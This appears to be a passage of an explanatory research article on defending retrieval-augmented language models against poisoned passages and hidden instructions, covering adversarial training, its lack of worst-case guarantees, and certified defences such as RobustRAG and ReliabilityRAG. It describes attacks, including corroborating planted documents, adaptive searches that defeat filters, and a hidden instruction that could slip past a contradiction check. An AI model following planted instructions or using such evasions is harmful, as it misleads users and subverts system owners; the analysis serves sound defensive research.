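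The training described so far is poorly suited to attacks that rely on agreement between documents. RAAT shows the model at most one false passage at a time. ATM's lists contain several, but its attacker is rewarded for each document separately, so its training doesn't encourage documents that support one another. Cordon-MAS has a similar weakness. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that corroborated each other, 70.3% got past its check for independent support.

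### The test nobody ran

None of these five poisoning studies includes an adversarially trained generator in its main comparisons, so the results don't show how RAAT, ATM or Tu and colleagues' method would do against these attacks. The studies by Hu, Lv, Wu, Yu and their colleagues tested rewording, reranking, filters, voting, isolation and agents, and the study by Pereira and colleagues tested ordinary systems.

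The omission is a pity, because the test would be fairly easy to run. Zhu and colleagues have published ATM's code, and the attack by Lv and colleagues requires only feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. Hu and colleagues planted one text among three retrieved passages, which is also close to how RAAT was trained. If RAAT couldn't lower the attack's success rate in that setting, it would be unlikely to help against five planted passages.

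### What a fair test needs

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker made little effort, so the attacker in a fair test should know how the defence works and learn from the defended model's answers. For ATM, a new attacker trained against the finished generator should be rewarded for causing a wrong final answer, not for high perplexity on one document. The retriever should also have to select the planted documents before they reach the generator. Nasr and colleagues also recommend using human attackers who have full details of the defence, and suggest that anyone proposing a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand.

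A study should also state the attacker's budget: the number of planted documents, the number of attempts, the feedback from each attempt and the computing power. The most useful result would be a curve of success rate against budget. The success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the rate for a hundred, as developers' own figures for hidden instructions show. Attacks also differ a lot in what they require. Lv and colleagues' attacker typically needs hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting documents and asking questions, which the system's owner might notice. Wu and colleagues spent about 1.3 cents on each passage that passed their own preliminary check, without interacting with the target system.

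Attack success rates should be reported alongside accuracy without an attack, because a model that refuses every question can't be misled. Yu and colleagues report both for Cordon-MAS, which answered only 60% of clean questions. When it did answer, it was right more often than the system without a defence, but overall it answered about 49% of clean questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. That is a modest loss given that attack success fell to 2.1%.

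Researchers should repeat the training and the attack with several random seeds. Yu and colleagues repeated their main test with a second seed, and the average attack success rate against Cordon-MAS was 0.8% instead of 2.1%. Results on individual datasets vary much more. In three of their experiments with the same language model, the attack success rate against the undefended system on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was 62%, 54% and 43%. With 50 questions per dataset, the standard error from sampling alone is about seven percentage points.

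Evaluations should average the results of several training runs and report the spread, because a developer can't know in advance which run will turn out well. With several attack runs, they should count a question as a success for the attacker if any run succeeds on it, because an attacker can keep whatever worked. If three attack runs each succeed on 30 of 100 questions, but together succeed on 55 different ones, the attack success rate is 55%.

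## Why does adversarial training give no worst-case guarantee?

If three attack runs have broken 55 questions out of 100, a fourth might break more, but it can't lower the count. The count is therefore a lower limit on the number of questions that some attack would break, and more testing never turns it into an upper limit. Adversarial training has the same problem, because its inner maximisation is a series of tests on the current model.

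### A lower limit where a guarantee needs an upper one

Take one question $q$ and a model with weights $\theta$. As before, $A(q)$ is the set of passage lists that the threat model allows. Let $T(q)$ be the lists that the training program actually tries. Every list it tries is an allowed list, so

$$\max_{c\in T(q)} L(\theta,q,c,y)\ \le\ \max_{c\in A(q)} L(\theta,q,c,y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss under the attacks someone tried, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A guarantee requires a proven upper bound $U$ on the worst-case loss. For accuracy the inequality reverses, so accuracy under the attacks someone tried is at least as high as worst-case accuracy.

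In the earlier RAAT example, the highest of the four losses on the bridge question was 1.1. Suppose training reduces the four losses to 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the lowest probability of the answer 1931 rises from 33% to 74%. Now suppose an attacker forges a council notice that "corrects" the opening date to 1947, and the loss with that notice is 3.0, which means the probability of 1931 is 5%. The true worst-case loss is then at least 3.0, ten times the highest of the four losses after training, and the training loss does not reflect it.

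Fang and colleagues trained on four versions of each of 4,500 questions, or 18,000 inputs in total, but there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible passages of 100 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion passages every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$ of them. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be $10^{100}$ possible passages.

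The two sides of the inequality are equal if the program tries everything the attacker could do. An attacker who could only use RAAT's four versions would be no mystery, since four losses would give the exact worst case for that question. A limit on how fast the loss can change would also help. If replacing one token changes the loss by at most $K$, and every allowed passage is within $r$ replacements of one that the program tried, then

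$$\max_{A(q)} L\ \le\ \max_{T(q)} L + Kr$$

If the highest loss among the passages tried is 0.3, with $K = 0.5$ and $r = 3$, the worst-case loss is at most 1.8. But a passage written from scratch can differ in all 100 tokens, which raises $r$ to 100 and the bound to 50.3, too high to be useful. Even $K = 0.5$ is optimistic when changing "1931" to "1947" reverses the evidence.

The training objective also averages over questions. An average loss of 0.1 over 100 questions can come from a loss of 10 on one question and zero on the rest, and an attacker will target that question.

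### When the search fails

A search can miss a harmful input that exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. The developers of these defences claimed, without proof, that they were robust even to an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. An attacker normally uses the gradient to work out how to change an image. These defences made the gradient useless for this, for instance by adding a step that has no gradient or by altering the image at random. The harmful images still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them with searches that worked around the obstacle. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits the developers had set on the attacker.

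They also listed five warning signs, such as when random guessing finds harmful images but a gradient search finds none. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observed that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as evidence of real robustness. Their absence isn't conclusive, because the signs don't cover every way a gradient can be misleading.

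Adversarial training can also unintentionally make a model look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits against small changes to every pixel. Its first layer learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero, so the classifier became truly robust to small changes. An attack that concentrates its changes on a few pixels can still push them over the threshold. But a gradient search for such an attack starts where small changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient gives it no direction to follow.

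This classifier had a lower training loss against gradient searches for concentrated changes than the classifiers trained on those changes, but attacks that don't use gradients defeated it. When Tramèr and Boneh trained one classifier against three types of change together, it also learned to block the search, and its accuracy was only 52% once they included gradient-free attacks. The training loss falls just as much when the search gets stuck as when the model becomes robust. The loss of ATM's generator could likewise fall because the attacker has stopped finding good documents.

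The measured robustness of a language model can depend heavily on the search used to attack it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against jailbreaks, including a version of Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text. A 100-step search that ignored the filter succeeded 8.0% of the time. When the search accounted for the filter, it succeeded 88.0% of the time, and with up to 500 steps it succeeded 99.3% of the time. The model and the filter were the same throughout, so a tester who used only the weakest search would have reported 92% robustness for a system whose robustness was less than 1%.

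Defences that alter the prompt at random still appeared more than 60% robust in these tests. Chen, Wei and colleagues don't believe that figure, because their attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to change the meaning of a request, so true robustness should be low. The randomness probably makes successful attacks harder to find more than it stops them from working. They also caution that a defence with a result near 0% may still be useful in practice, since most attackers know less about the system than theirs did.

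### New questions

Even if a training program could find the true worst case for every training question, the model could still fail on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the gap between training and new examples can be for images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, their network learned to classify every training image correctly even under attack. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one.

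They also proved that robust learning can need far more examples, whatever the training method. An invented case with their type of data shows why. Each input consists of 10,000 numbers, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the difference in any single number. A simple classifier takes one example from the first class as a template, multiplies each number in a new input by the matching number in the template, and adds up the products. For a new member of the first class the sum is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

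The template is mostly noise, though, and its numbers have an average absolute value of about 4. An attacker who shifts each number of the new input by 0.25, in the direction opposite to the sign of the matching template number, lowers the sum by about 10,200 and eliminates the lead. If the template is the average of ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the average absolute value drops to about 1.5. The same attack then lowers the sum by only 3,800.

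Schmidt and colleagues found that the number of training examples needed to resist an attacker can grow roughly with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker can make to an input, even when one example is enough without an attacker. This depends on the data. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, a classifier that first rounds each number needs no extra examples.

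Later work is divided on whether more data solves the problem. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions change under attack, so a developer can reduce it with unlabeled examples. For retrieval, these would be questions without verified answers, which are plentiful. But a model should change its answer when its documents are properly updated, so perfect stability is the wrong aim. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied accuracy without an attack, where adversarially trained models tend to do worse than ordinary ones. They proved that in some simple settings more data widens this gap before narrowing it.

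These theorems are not about language models, which already have a great deal of general knowledge when adversarial training begins. But they show that we can't assume robustness on a few thousand training questions will carry over to new ones. ATM's uneven results on PopQA's unfamiliar questions are a reason to take the problem seriously.

### Robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

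Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple classification task, robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. Each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the correct label, and many weak features, which match it only slightly more often than not. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or add up the weak ones. One attack makes a small change to every feature, which can reverse the sum of the weak ones without flipping the strong one. The other makes a large change to a single feature, which can flip the strong one but barely moves the sum. However a classifier is trained, its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

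A retrieval system could face a similar choice. Suppose the prompt contains an official record of the bridge's opening and four news pages. A generator that follows the record withstands four false news pages but fails if someone forges the record. One that follows the majority withstands a forged record but fails if all four news pages are false. A language model can weigh several kinds of evidence, and nobody has proved that it has to choose between these weaknesses. Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that their simple task shows what happens with real data.

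They found the trade-off in trained image classifiers. Their two training strategies closely resemble those Fang and colleagues later compared. The "max" strategy trains on the most damaging type of attack for each image, as RAAT does with its versions, and the "avg" strategy trains on all types, like training on all four versions. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can use whichever of two attack types does more damage to each image. The column for separate models gives the lower of the two specialised models' scores, which a single model would match if there were no trade-off.

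| Images and attack types | Separate models | "Max" | "Avg" | "Max", mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: small changes everywhere, or rotation and shift | 91.4 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR10: small changes everywhere, or rotation and shift | 71.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR10: small changes everywhere, or concentrated changes | 66.2 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 |

Training on the worst type beat training on all types by 0.5 to 1.7 points, but neither strategy matched the separate models. The gain is about as modest as RAAT's over training on all four versions.

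The last column, which shows mixed attacks, is more worrying for RAAT. A mixed attack combines weaker forms of both types in one image, for example a slight rotation with slight changes to the pixels. On digits, it cut accuracy by another 21 points, although the classifier had trained on each type. RAAT's training never combines its three types of noise, but a real attacker could plant a false passage, push the gold passage out of the top $k$ and hide an instruction on the same page.

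One remedy, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), is a single search that draws on every perturbation type at each step. This may find more damaging changes than separate searches, but it still covers only the types its designer listed.

### Why a proof is hard to compute

A proof has to cover every allowed input without trying each one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit creates two cases, so $n$ units create up to $2^n$. Katz and colleagues verified networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 such units and so, in principle, about $10^{90}$ cases. Many of the units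 did not matter, and their program proved several properties. Checking such networks is now an established field, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight competing teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The worst case is harder to find in language models because of attention, the operation by which each token draws on the others. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors, called the query and the key, and turns the scores into weights. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if every number in their vectors can vary within its own range. When the score can vary by a moderate amount (between 1.12 and 2 units), no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to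 within 0.5% of the output's range unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Ataei also found an exception. The exact worst case for one attention head is fast to compute if each token comes from a fixed list, such as the synonyms of a word. With 100 tokens and ten candidates for each, there are $10^{100}$ possible inputs, but the method needs to compute only about 10,000 scores. The result doesn't extend directly to a whole model because, after the first layer, each token's vector depends on the other tokens, so the candidates no longer vary independently.

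Practical tools therefore compute an upper limit that may be too high. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the standard way to do this for the products inside attention. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, their product $xy$ never exceeds 1. The standard method replaces the product with the plane $x - y + 1$, which is never below it but reaches 3 when $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, where the product is −1. A second plane, $y - x + 1$, is exact at that point but too high at others. The lower of the two at each point never exceeds 1, but it isn't a plane, and carrying both planes through every later operation would take exponentially more time.

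Errors of this kind build up from layer to layer. If each layer made the range of possible values twice as wide as necessary, the range after the 12 layers of GPT-2 small would be 4,096 times too wide. The tool would then report a possible failure where none exists. Liu, Zhang and Zhao found a tighter way to combine the two planes and tested it on ten sentiment classifiers, including the small model TinyBERT. They write that the verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". On GPT-2 small, Ataei's limits were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of the usual tools, but they apply to one head at a time and to changes in its input vectors, not to whole passages.

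A developer can also train the model to lower the upper limit $U$ itself. This is called certified training, and unlike adversarial training it gives a guarantee if the limit ends up low enough. But if the limit is far too high, training penalises the model for failures that can't happen, which makes it less accurate. Tramèr and Boneh noted in 2019 that provable limits for image classifiers were much weaker than the robustness adversarial training reached in tests. The limits are also loose for transformers, which makes certified training even harder for a model with billions of parameters.

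Another approach averages a model's output over many randomly altered copies of the input, which makes it possible to prove robustness without analyzing the network's layers. Chen, Wei and colleagues used it on a GPT-4o system that detects harmful requests and certified the system against changes to about two tokens on average, far fewer than the hundred a planted passage can add.

### What a clean test record can prove

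Testing can put an upper limit on how often attacks from a particular source succeed. For example, the filter in RAGuard allowed no successful attack on 190 questions. If each attack independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success in 190 trials is $(1-p)^{190}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1.6%, so at 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 1.6%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so establishing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

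The limit holds only if the trials are independent. If the 190 attacks were 19 groups of ten near-copies, they would count as only 19 trials, and the limit would rise to about 15%. The limit also applies only to a single attempt, not to an attacker who can keep trying.

The result also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. RAGuard's test used passages that a language model had rewritten without feedback, so the 1.6% limit doesn't apply to an attacker who gets feedback. Suppose only one in a billion of the $10^{470}$ possible passages is harmful. Random testing would almost certainly find none, but $10^{461}$ harmful passages would exist, and a search guided by the model's answers might find one within a few thousand attempts.

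### Two worlds with the same documents

All of these limits would disappear with unlimited computing power and data. The next one wouldn't. Consider two possible worlds:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True year of opening | 1931 | 1947 |
| Genuine passage | "The bridge opened in 1931." | "The bridge opened in 1947." |
| Planted passage | "The bridge opened in 1947." | "The bridge opened in 1931." |
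| Passages in the prompt | Both | Both |

If the order of the passages carries no information and the model has no other evidence about the bridge, its input is the same in both worlds, so it answers 1931 with the same probability $p$ in both. It is right with probability $p$ in world A and at most $1-p$ in world B, so in at least one of them it is right no more than 50% of the time. If an attacker can add four passages with four different years to a single genuine one, there are five such worlds, and in at least one of them the model is right no more than 20% of the time.

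No training method can avoid this, even one with perfect inner maximisation. If the training data contains both worlds equally often, the average loss is $-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)$, which has a minimum of 0.693 at $p=0.5$. If the data contains only questions like world A, the loss can fall to zero, but the model then learns a behaviour that fails completely in world B.

An attacker who knows what rule a model uses to break ties between conflicting passages can write a false passage that the rule favors, whatever the rule is. For example, a model that always prefers the earlier date might happen to be right about the actual bridge's opening year, but the attacker can plant a false earlier date for the next question.

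The argument depends on its assumptions, and a system can escape it by breaking one of them:

- The model may know the answer from its parametric memory. This protects well-known facts, but retrieval is most useful for obscure and recent ones.
- The system may know which source each passage came from, and the attacker may be unable to forge a trusted source. The two prompts then differ.
- The attacker may be able to plant only a minority of the passages. If three of five passages are always genuine and agree with one another, the majority is right in both worlds. Certificates by voting rely on a limit of this kind.
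- The system may be able to check further, for example by searching another collection that the attacker can't reach.

A model may also decline to answer when its documents conflict. It then avoids a wrong answer in both worlds, but the attacker has stopped it from giving the right one.

A model could also distinguish false passages from true ones if the false ones had some trace in their wording. Fang and colleagues found that, after RAAT training, the model's internal states for prompts with a counterfactual passage were clearly separate from those for the other three versions. This could mean that the model detects swapped answers, but it could also just mean that it detects disagreement between two passages, which is the same whichever passage is false. Even if there is a real trace, it stops helping once an attacker writes passages without it.

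Ignoring hidden instructions, however, is right in both worlds, so the two-world argument doesn't rule out a model that resists all of them. The problems of search and verification still make it hard to prove that a trained model does so.

### Robust without a proof

A model can be robust even if nobody has proved it. The best evidence for this comes from Athalye and colleagues. Of the nine defences, only two didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Most of the others had only seemed robust. Athalye and colleagues attacked one of the two, the method of Mądry and colleagues, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10. They found nothing that contradicted its original claims.

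A failed proof doesn't show that a model is weak. Ataei points out that when a tool doesn't measure how loose its bounds are, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from a loose bound or a fragile model. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 100 questions and a certificate proves that 35 others are safe. No one knows whether the remaining 45 are safe. Adversarial training may well reduce the number of questions on which attacks succeed, and it may make many of the 45 safe, but only a proof can show which ones.

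The weight that possibility deserves depends on how hard others have tried to find failures and how large the set of allowed attacks is. Mądry and colleagues' narrow claim, about tiny changes to pixels, survived determined attempts to refute it. For language models, the range of allowed changes is much wider, and most of the trained defences against hidden instructions and jailbreaks that were tested against adaptive attackers failed. Researchers have barely tested the trained defences against false passages in this way. For questions that fit the two-world argument, no model could be reliably right in both worlds, so the problem is more than a missing proof.

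## What do methods with a guarantee do differently?

Adversarial training changes the model's weights but still lets every passage influence the whole answer. Methods with a guarantee mostly leave the weights unchanged and limit how much any one passage can affect the answer. Their proofs assume that each planted passage does as much harm as the system's structure allows, so they don't have to consider every text an attacker might write, which a guarantee from training alone would have to do.

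*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which it describes as the first certified defence of this kind. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. The attacker may know everything about the system and choose the content and rank of up to $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved passages.

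### A certificate by voting

The certificate is easiest to derive when the model picks from a fixed list of options. Suppose ten passages give ten separate answers, with seven for A, two for B and one for C. The most damaging thing a corrupted passage can do is move one vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two. After $r$ corruptions, A has $7-r$ votes and B has $2+r$, so A stays ahead if

$$r < \frac{7-2}{2} = 2.5$$

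With two corrupted passages, A still leads 5 to 4, but with three, B leads 5 to 4. The calculation doesn't depend on what the corrupted passages say, so the result holds for any wording.

This calculation assumes the attacker can rewrite any of the passages. Xiang and colleagues' main certificate is for an attacker who can only add passages, and $k'$ new passages push the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones out of the top $k$. The certificate therefore counts the votes of the remaining $k-k'$ passages and requires a lead of more than $k'$ votes. If the two lowest-ranked passages in the example both voted for A, two planted passages would again leave A ahead by 5 to 4. But if those two passages were the ones that voted for B, A would still win even with three planted passages.

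Xiang and colleagues tested their system with Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. It answered 81% correctly without an attack, and they certified 71% against one planted passage among ten. For an attacker who can rewrite any one passage, the certified share was 59%. With three planted passages, the certified share stayed above 50%. With five, it was zero because the genuine passages could no longer outnumber the planted ones.

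Computing these figures requires the clean search results and the correct answer, and a system in use has neither. The certificate therefore measures how well the method does on a set of test questions, and a user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

### Combining answers in free text

Plain voting fails when the model writes its own answers, because "1931" and "It opened in 1931" would count as different votes. RobustRAG has two ways around this. The first counts keywords:

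1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says "I don't know".
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
3. The program keeps a keyword if it appears in at least $\min(\alpha n, \beta)$ answers, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passages.

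Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 3, and eight of ten passages produce an answer about the Harwick Bridge. The threshold is 2.4. If six answers contain "1931" and only the planted passage's answer contains "1947", only "1931" passes. The protection weakens when few passages are useful. If only two genuine passages and the planted one produced answers, the threshold would be 0.9 and "1947" would pass too.

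The certification program starts with the nine genuine passages left after one planted passage displaces the tenth. The planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count. In the example, "1931" is always kept and "1947" never is, but the attacker can decide whether a keyword with a count of two is kept. If "steel" and "1928" both have that count, there are four possible keyword lists. The program generates an answer for each list and certifies the question only if all four answers are correct. With more than 15 such keywords, there are too many lists to check, so the program counts the question as uncertified.

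The second way, decoding aggregation, combines the model's predictions while it writes. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token from each passage separately, and a program adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold $\eta$, the program picks the token with the highest total. Otherwise it picks the token the model would write without any passages, which an attacker can't influence.

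A probability can't exceed 1, so each planted passage can change the lead by at most 1. Suppose the nine genuine passages give "1931" a total of 6.3 and "1947" a total of 0.9, a lead of 5.4. With one planted passage, the lead is still at least 4.4. For short answers the threshold $\eta$ is 0, so "1931" is certain to be chosen. For longer texts Xiang and colleagues used a larger $\eta$, such as 4. An attack could then push a lead of 4.5 below the threshold, so the certificate has to cover two possible continuations, one with the leading token and one with the token the model writes without passages. It follows every branch to its end and takes the worst of the finished texts.

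### What RobustRAG certified

The table gives clean scores followed by certified scores, for one planted passage among ten. An answer to a question counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. GPT-3.5 rated the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Model | Aggregation | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Keywords | 71.0 / 38.0 | 61.0 / 26.0 | 64.8 / 46.6 |
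| Mistral-7B | Decoding | 62.0 / 37.0 | 62.0 / 29.0 | 63.4 / 51.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Keywords | 64.0 / 34.0 | 56.0 / 31.0 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Decoding | 61.0 / 31.0 | 53.0 / 36.0 | 62.4 / 41.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Keywords | 56.4 / 37.8 | 54.2 / 37.0 | 59.4 / 24.0 |

The loss of clean accuracy varies. Without a defence, Llama-2 scored 61% on RealtimeQA and 57% on Natural Questions, about the same as with RobustRAG. With RobustRAG, GPT-3.5 fell from 65.4% to 56.4% on RealtimeQA. Its biographies fell from 76.6 to 59.4 points, probably because a list of keywords leaves out much of what a longer text needs.

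Certified accuracy on free-text questions is only about half of clean accuracy or a little more, but real attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for. With keyword aggregation, Mistral still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly when one passage contained either a hidden instruction or false claims. Without a defence, it answered 5% correctly with the hidden instruction and 16% with the false claims. The defended model's worst-case accuracy on these questions is therefore between 38%, its certified accuracy, and 72%. The tests used 100 questions per set, so certified accuracy on other questions of the same type could easily be ten points higher or lower.

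With Mistral on one A100, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as an undefended system. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each of the ten calls reads only one passage. For short answers with one worked example in the prompt, keyword aggregation took 1.22 seconds and decoding aggregation 0.51, compared with 0.44 without a defence. With four worked examples, which the model must reread for every passage, the two methods took 1.68 and 1.32 seconds.

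Decoding aggregation also needs the model's token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5, because each token would have required a separate set of API calls.

### Looking for contradictions

RobustRAG throws away the passages before writing the final answer, which hurts long texts most. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the passages that seem trustworthy and lets the model read them together. The model first answers from each passage separately, as in RobustRAG, and the system drops passages that produce "I don't know". A second, smaller model then checks each pair of answers for a contradiction. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the first model writes the final answer from that set.

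If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. Suppose the first and third passages give 1931, and the second and fourth give 1947. The system chooses the first and third because that pair includes the top result. This rule assumes that attackers find high ranks harder to reach, which is plausible for a web search engine whose operators have long fought spam. It is less plausible for a plain dense retriever, where a planted passage can outscore every genuine one. Xiang and colleagues assume that attackers can manipulate ranks, so their method doesn't rely on them.

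If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the system is guaranteed to select exactly the genuine ones. Genuine passages never contradict one another, so together they form a consistent set. A planted passage contradicts every genuine one, so a consistent set that includes a planted passage can't include any genuine ones. The genuine passages therefore form the largest consistent set, which is the one the system selects.

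Real checkers make mistakes, so Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting any planted passage shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. With $m$ genuine passages, the error rates must satisfy

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the chance of seeing a contradiction between two genuine answers, $\epsilon_2$ is the chance of missing one between a genuine and a planted answer, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\mu$ and $\delta$ are small constants, with $\mu$ below one half. For ten passages, two of them planted, and $\mu = 0.4$, the checker may wrongly see a contradiction in fewer than 5% of genuine pairs and miss fewer than about 17% of real ones. For 50 passages, ten of them planted, the first limit drops to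 1%. The result holds only for large $k$, but the larger $k$ is, the fewer false alarms it tolerates.

A real checker may not meet these conditions. The one Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, although those scores also count errors that wouldn't matter here. Assuming a fixed error probability also favours the defence, because an attacker can look for wording that the checker gets wrong.

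The theorem covers the choice of passages and doesn't give a share of questions on which the answer is certain to be correct, so ReliabilityRAG has no counterpart to RobustRAG's certified accuracy. The figures below are measured results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained a hidden instruction:

| Method | Questions, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
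|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The questions come from Natural Questions. ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and its advantage over RobustRAG is largest for biographies. It needs up to 11 calls to the generator and 45 comparisons between answers for ten passages.

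The proof also depends on planted passages producing answers that contradict the genuine ones. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack has to do this to be worthwhile. But a page that gives the right opening year and contains a hidden instruction to recommend a tour operator might produce the answer "1931", followed by an advertisement. That answer doesn't contradict the genuine ones, so the page could reach the final prompt. RobustRAG's keyword count would probably drop the operator's name, because only one answer contains it.

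Checking every possible set of passages takes too long when there are many, so Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, favouring high ranks, and look for contradictions between the 20 resulting answers. With 50 passages and the default weights, the lowest-ranked passage has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 pairs. Much of the method's resistance to attacks at low ranks therefore comes from rarely reading those passages. Shen and colleagues report that accuracy held up fairly well when the lowest-ranked 40% of passages were corrupted, but those passages together carry less than 4% of the default weight. When the attack was at rank 1, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 72% to 54%.

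### Bounding a vector instead of an answer

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a limit on how far planted passages can move a vector that represents the retrieved text, but it doesn't guarantee the answer. With eight passages, the method forms all 56 combinations of three and turns each into a vector. It then picks the combination whose vector has the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of the other vectors. The generator receives a weighted average of the vectors of the three passages in that combination.

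At these settings, the guarantee covers one planted passage but not two. If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 combinations (62.5%) are clean, but only 20 (36%) are clean if two are planted.

The proof compares the combination selected under attack with the one selected without it. Each is the centre of a ball that contains more than half of the combinations, so the two balls share at least one combination. The angle between the centres therefore can't exceed the sum of the two radii. Because the method only approximates the smallest ball, the final bound is three times the radius the program measures.

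This bound doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In Tan and colleagues' main tests, the average bound under attack ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, questions and attack, and two vectors 90 degrees apart are unrelated by this measure. Even a much smaller angle wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, because changing 1931 to 1947 in a passage barely changes its vector.

Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume a strict separation between clean and poisoned vectors, but in their appendix they call separation necessary for ensuring that the method selects clean passages. The two statements are compatible if the first refers only to the bound on the angle. Even then, protecting the answer requires selecting clean passages, and separation is least likely when a false passage closely copies a genuine one.

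The proof also doesn't cover some of their tests. With four of 20 passages planted, only 49% of the combinations of three are clean, and only 28% of the combinations of five, so the condition for the guarantee isn't met. In those tests the program also sampled 200 or more combinations. Tan and colleagues prove that sampling is unlikely to overestimate the radius, but a guarantee requires protection against underestimating it. In practice, they found little difference between sampling and using every combination.

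PRA-RAG's measured results are better than its guarantee. With Mistral and one planted passage among eight, attack success was 1% on Natural Questions and 3% on HotpotQA, compared with 9% and 24% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was lower, at 62% against RobustRAG's 66% on Natural Questions and 37% against 56% on HotpotQA. PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question and RobustRAG took 26 to 27. That is more than 15 times as long as RobustRAG took in Xiang and colleagues' own tests, so running time depends a lot on the implementation. With 16 passages, PRA-RAG took more than a minute when it included every combination and about 12 seconds with sampling.

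### RAGPart and RAGMask

Defending at the retrieval stage avoids these repeated calls to the generator, but Pathmanathan and colleagues prove little about the two defences they propose there. RAGPart splits each document into $N$ fragments, converts them to vectors and averages the vectors over every combination of $k$ fragments. It searches once per combination and passes the documents that appear most often in the results to the generator. If an attacker has added retrieval-boosting text to two of five fragments, nine of the ten combinations of three contain some of it, but only three contain both affected fragments. Most combinations are therefore safe if averaging makes a single affected fragment harmless.

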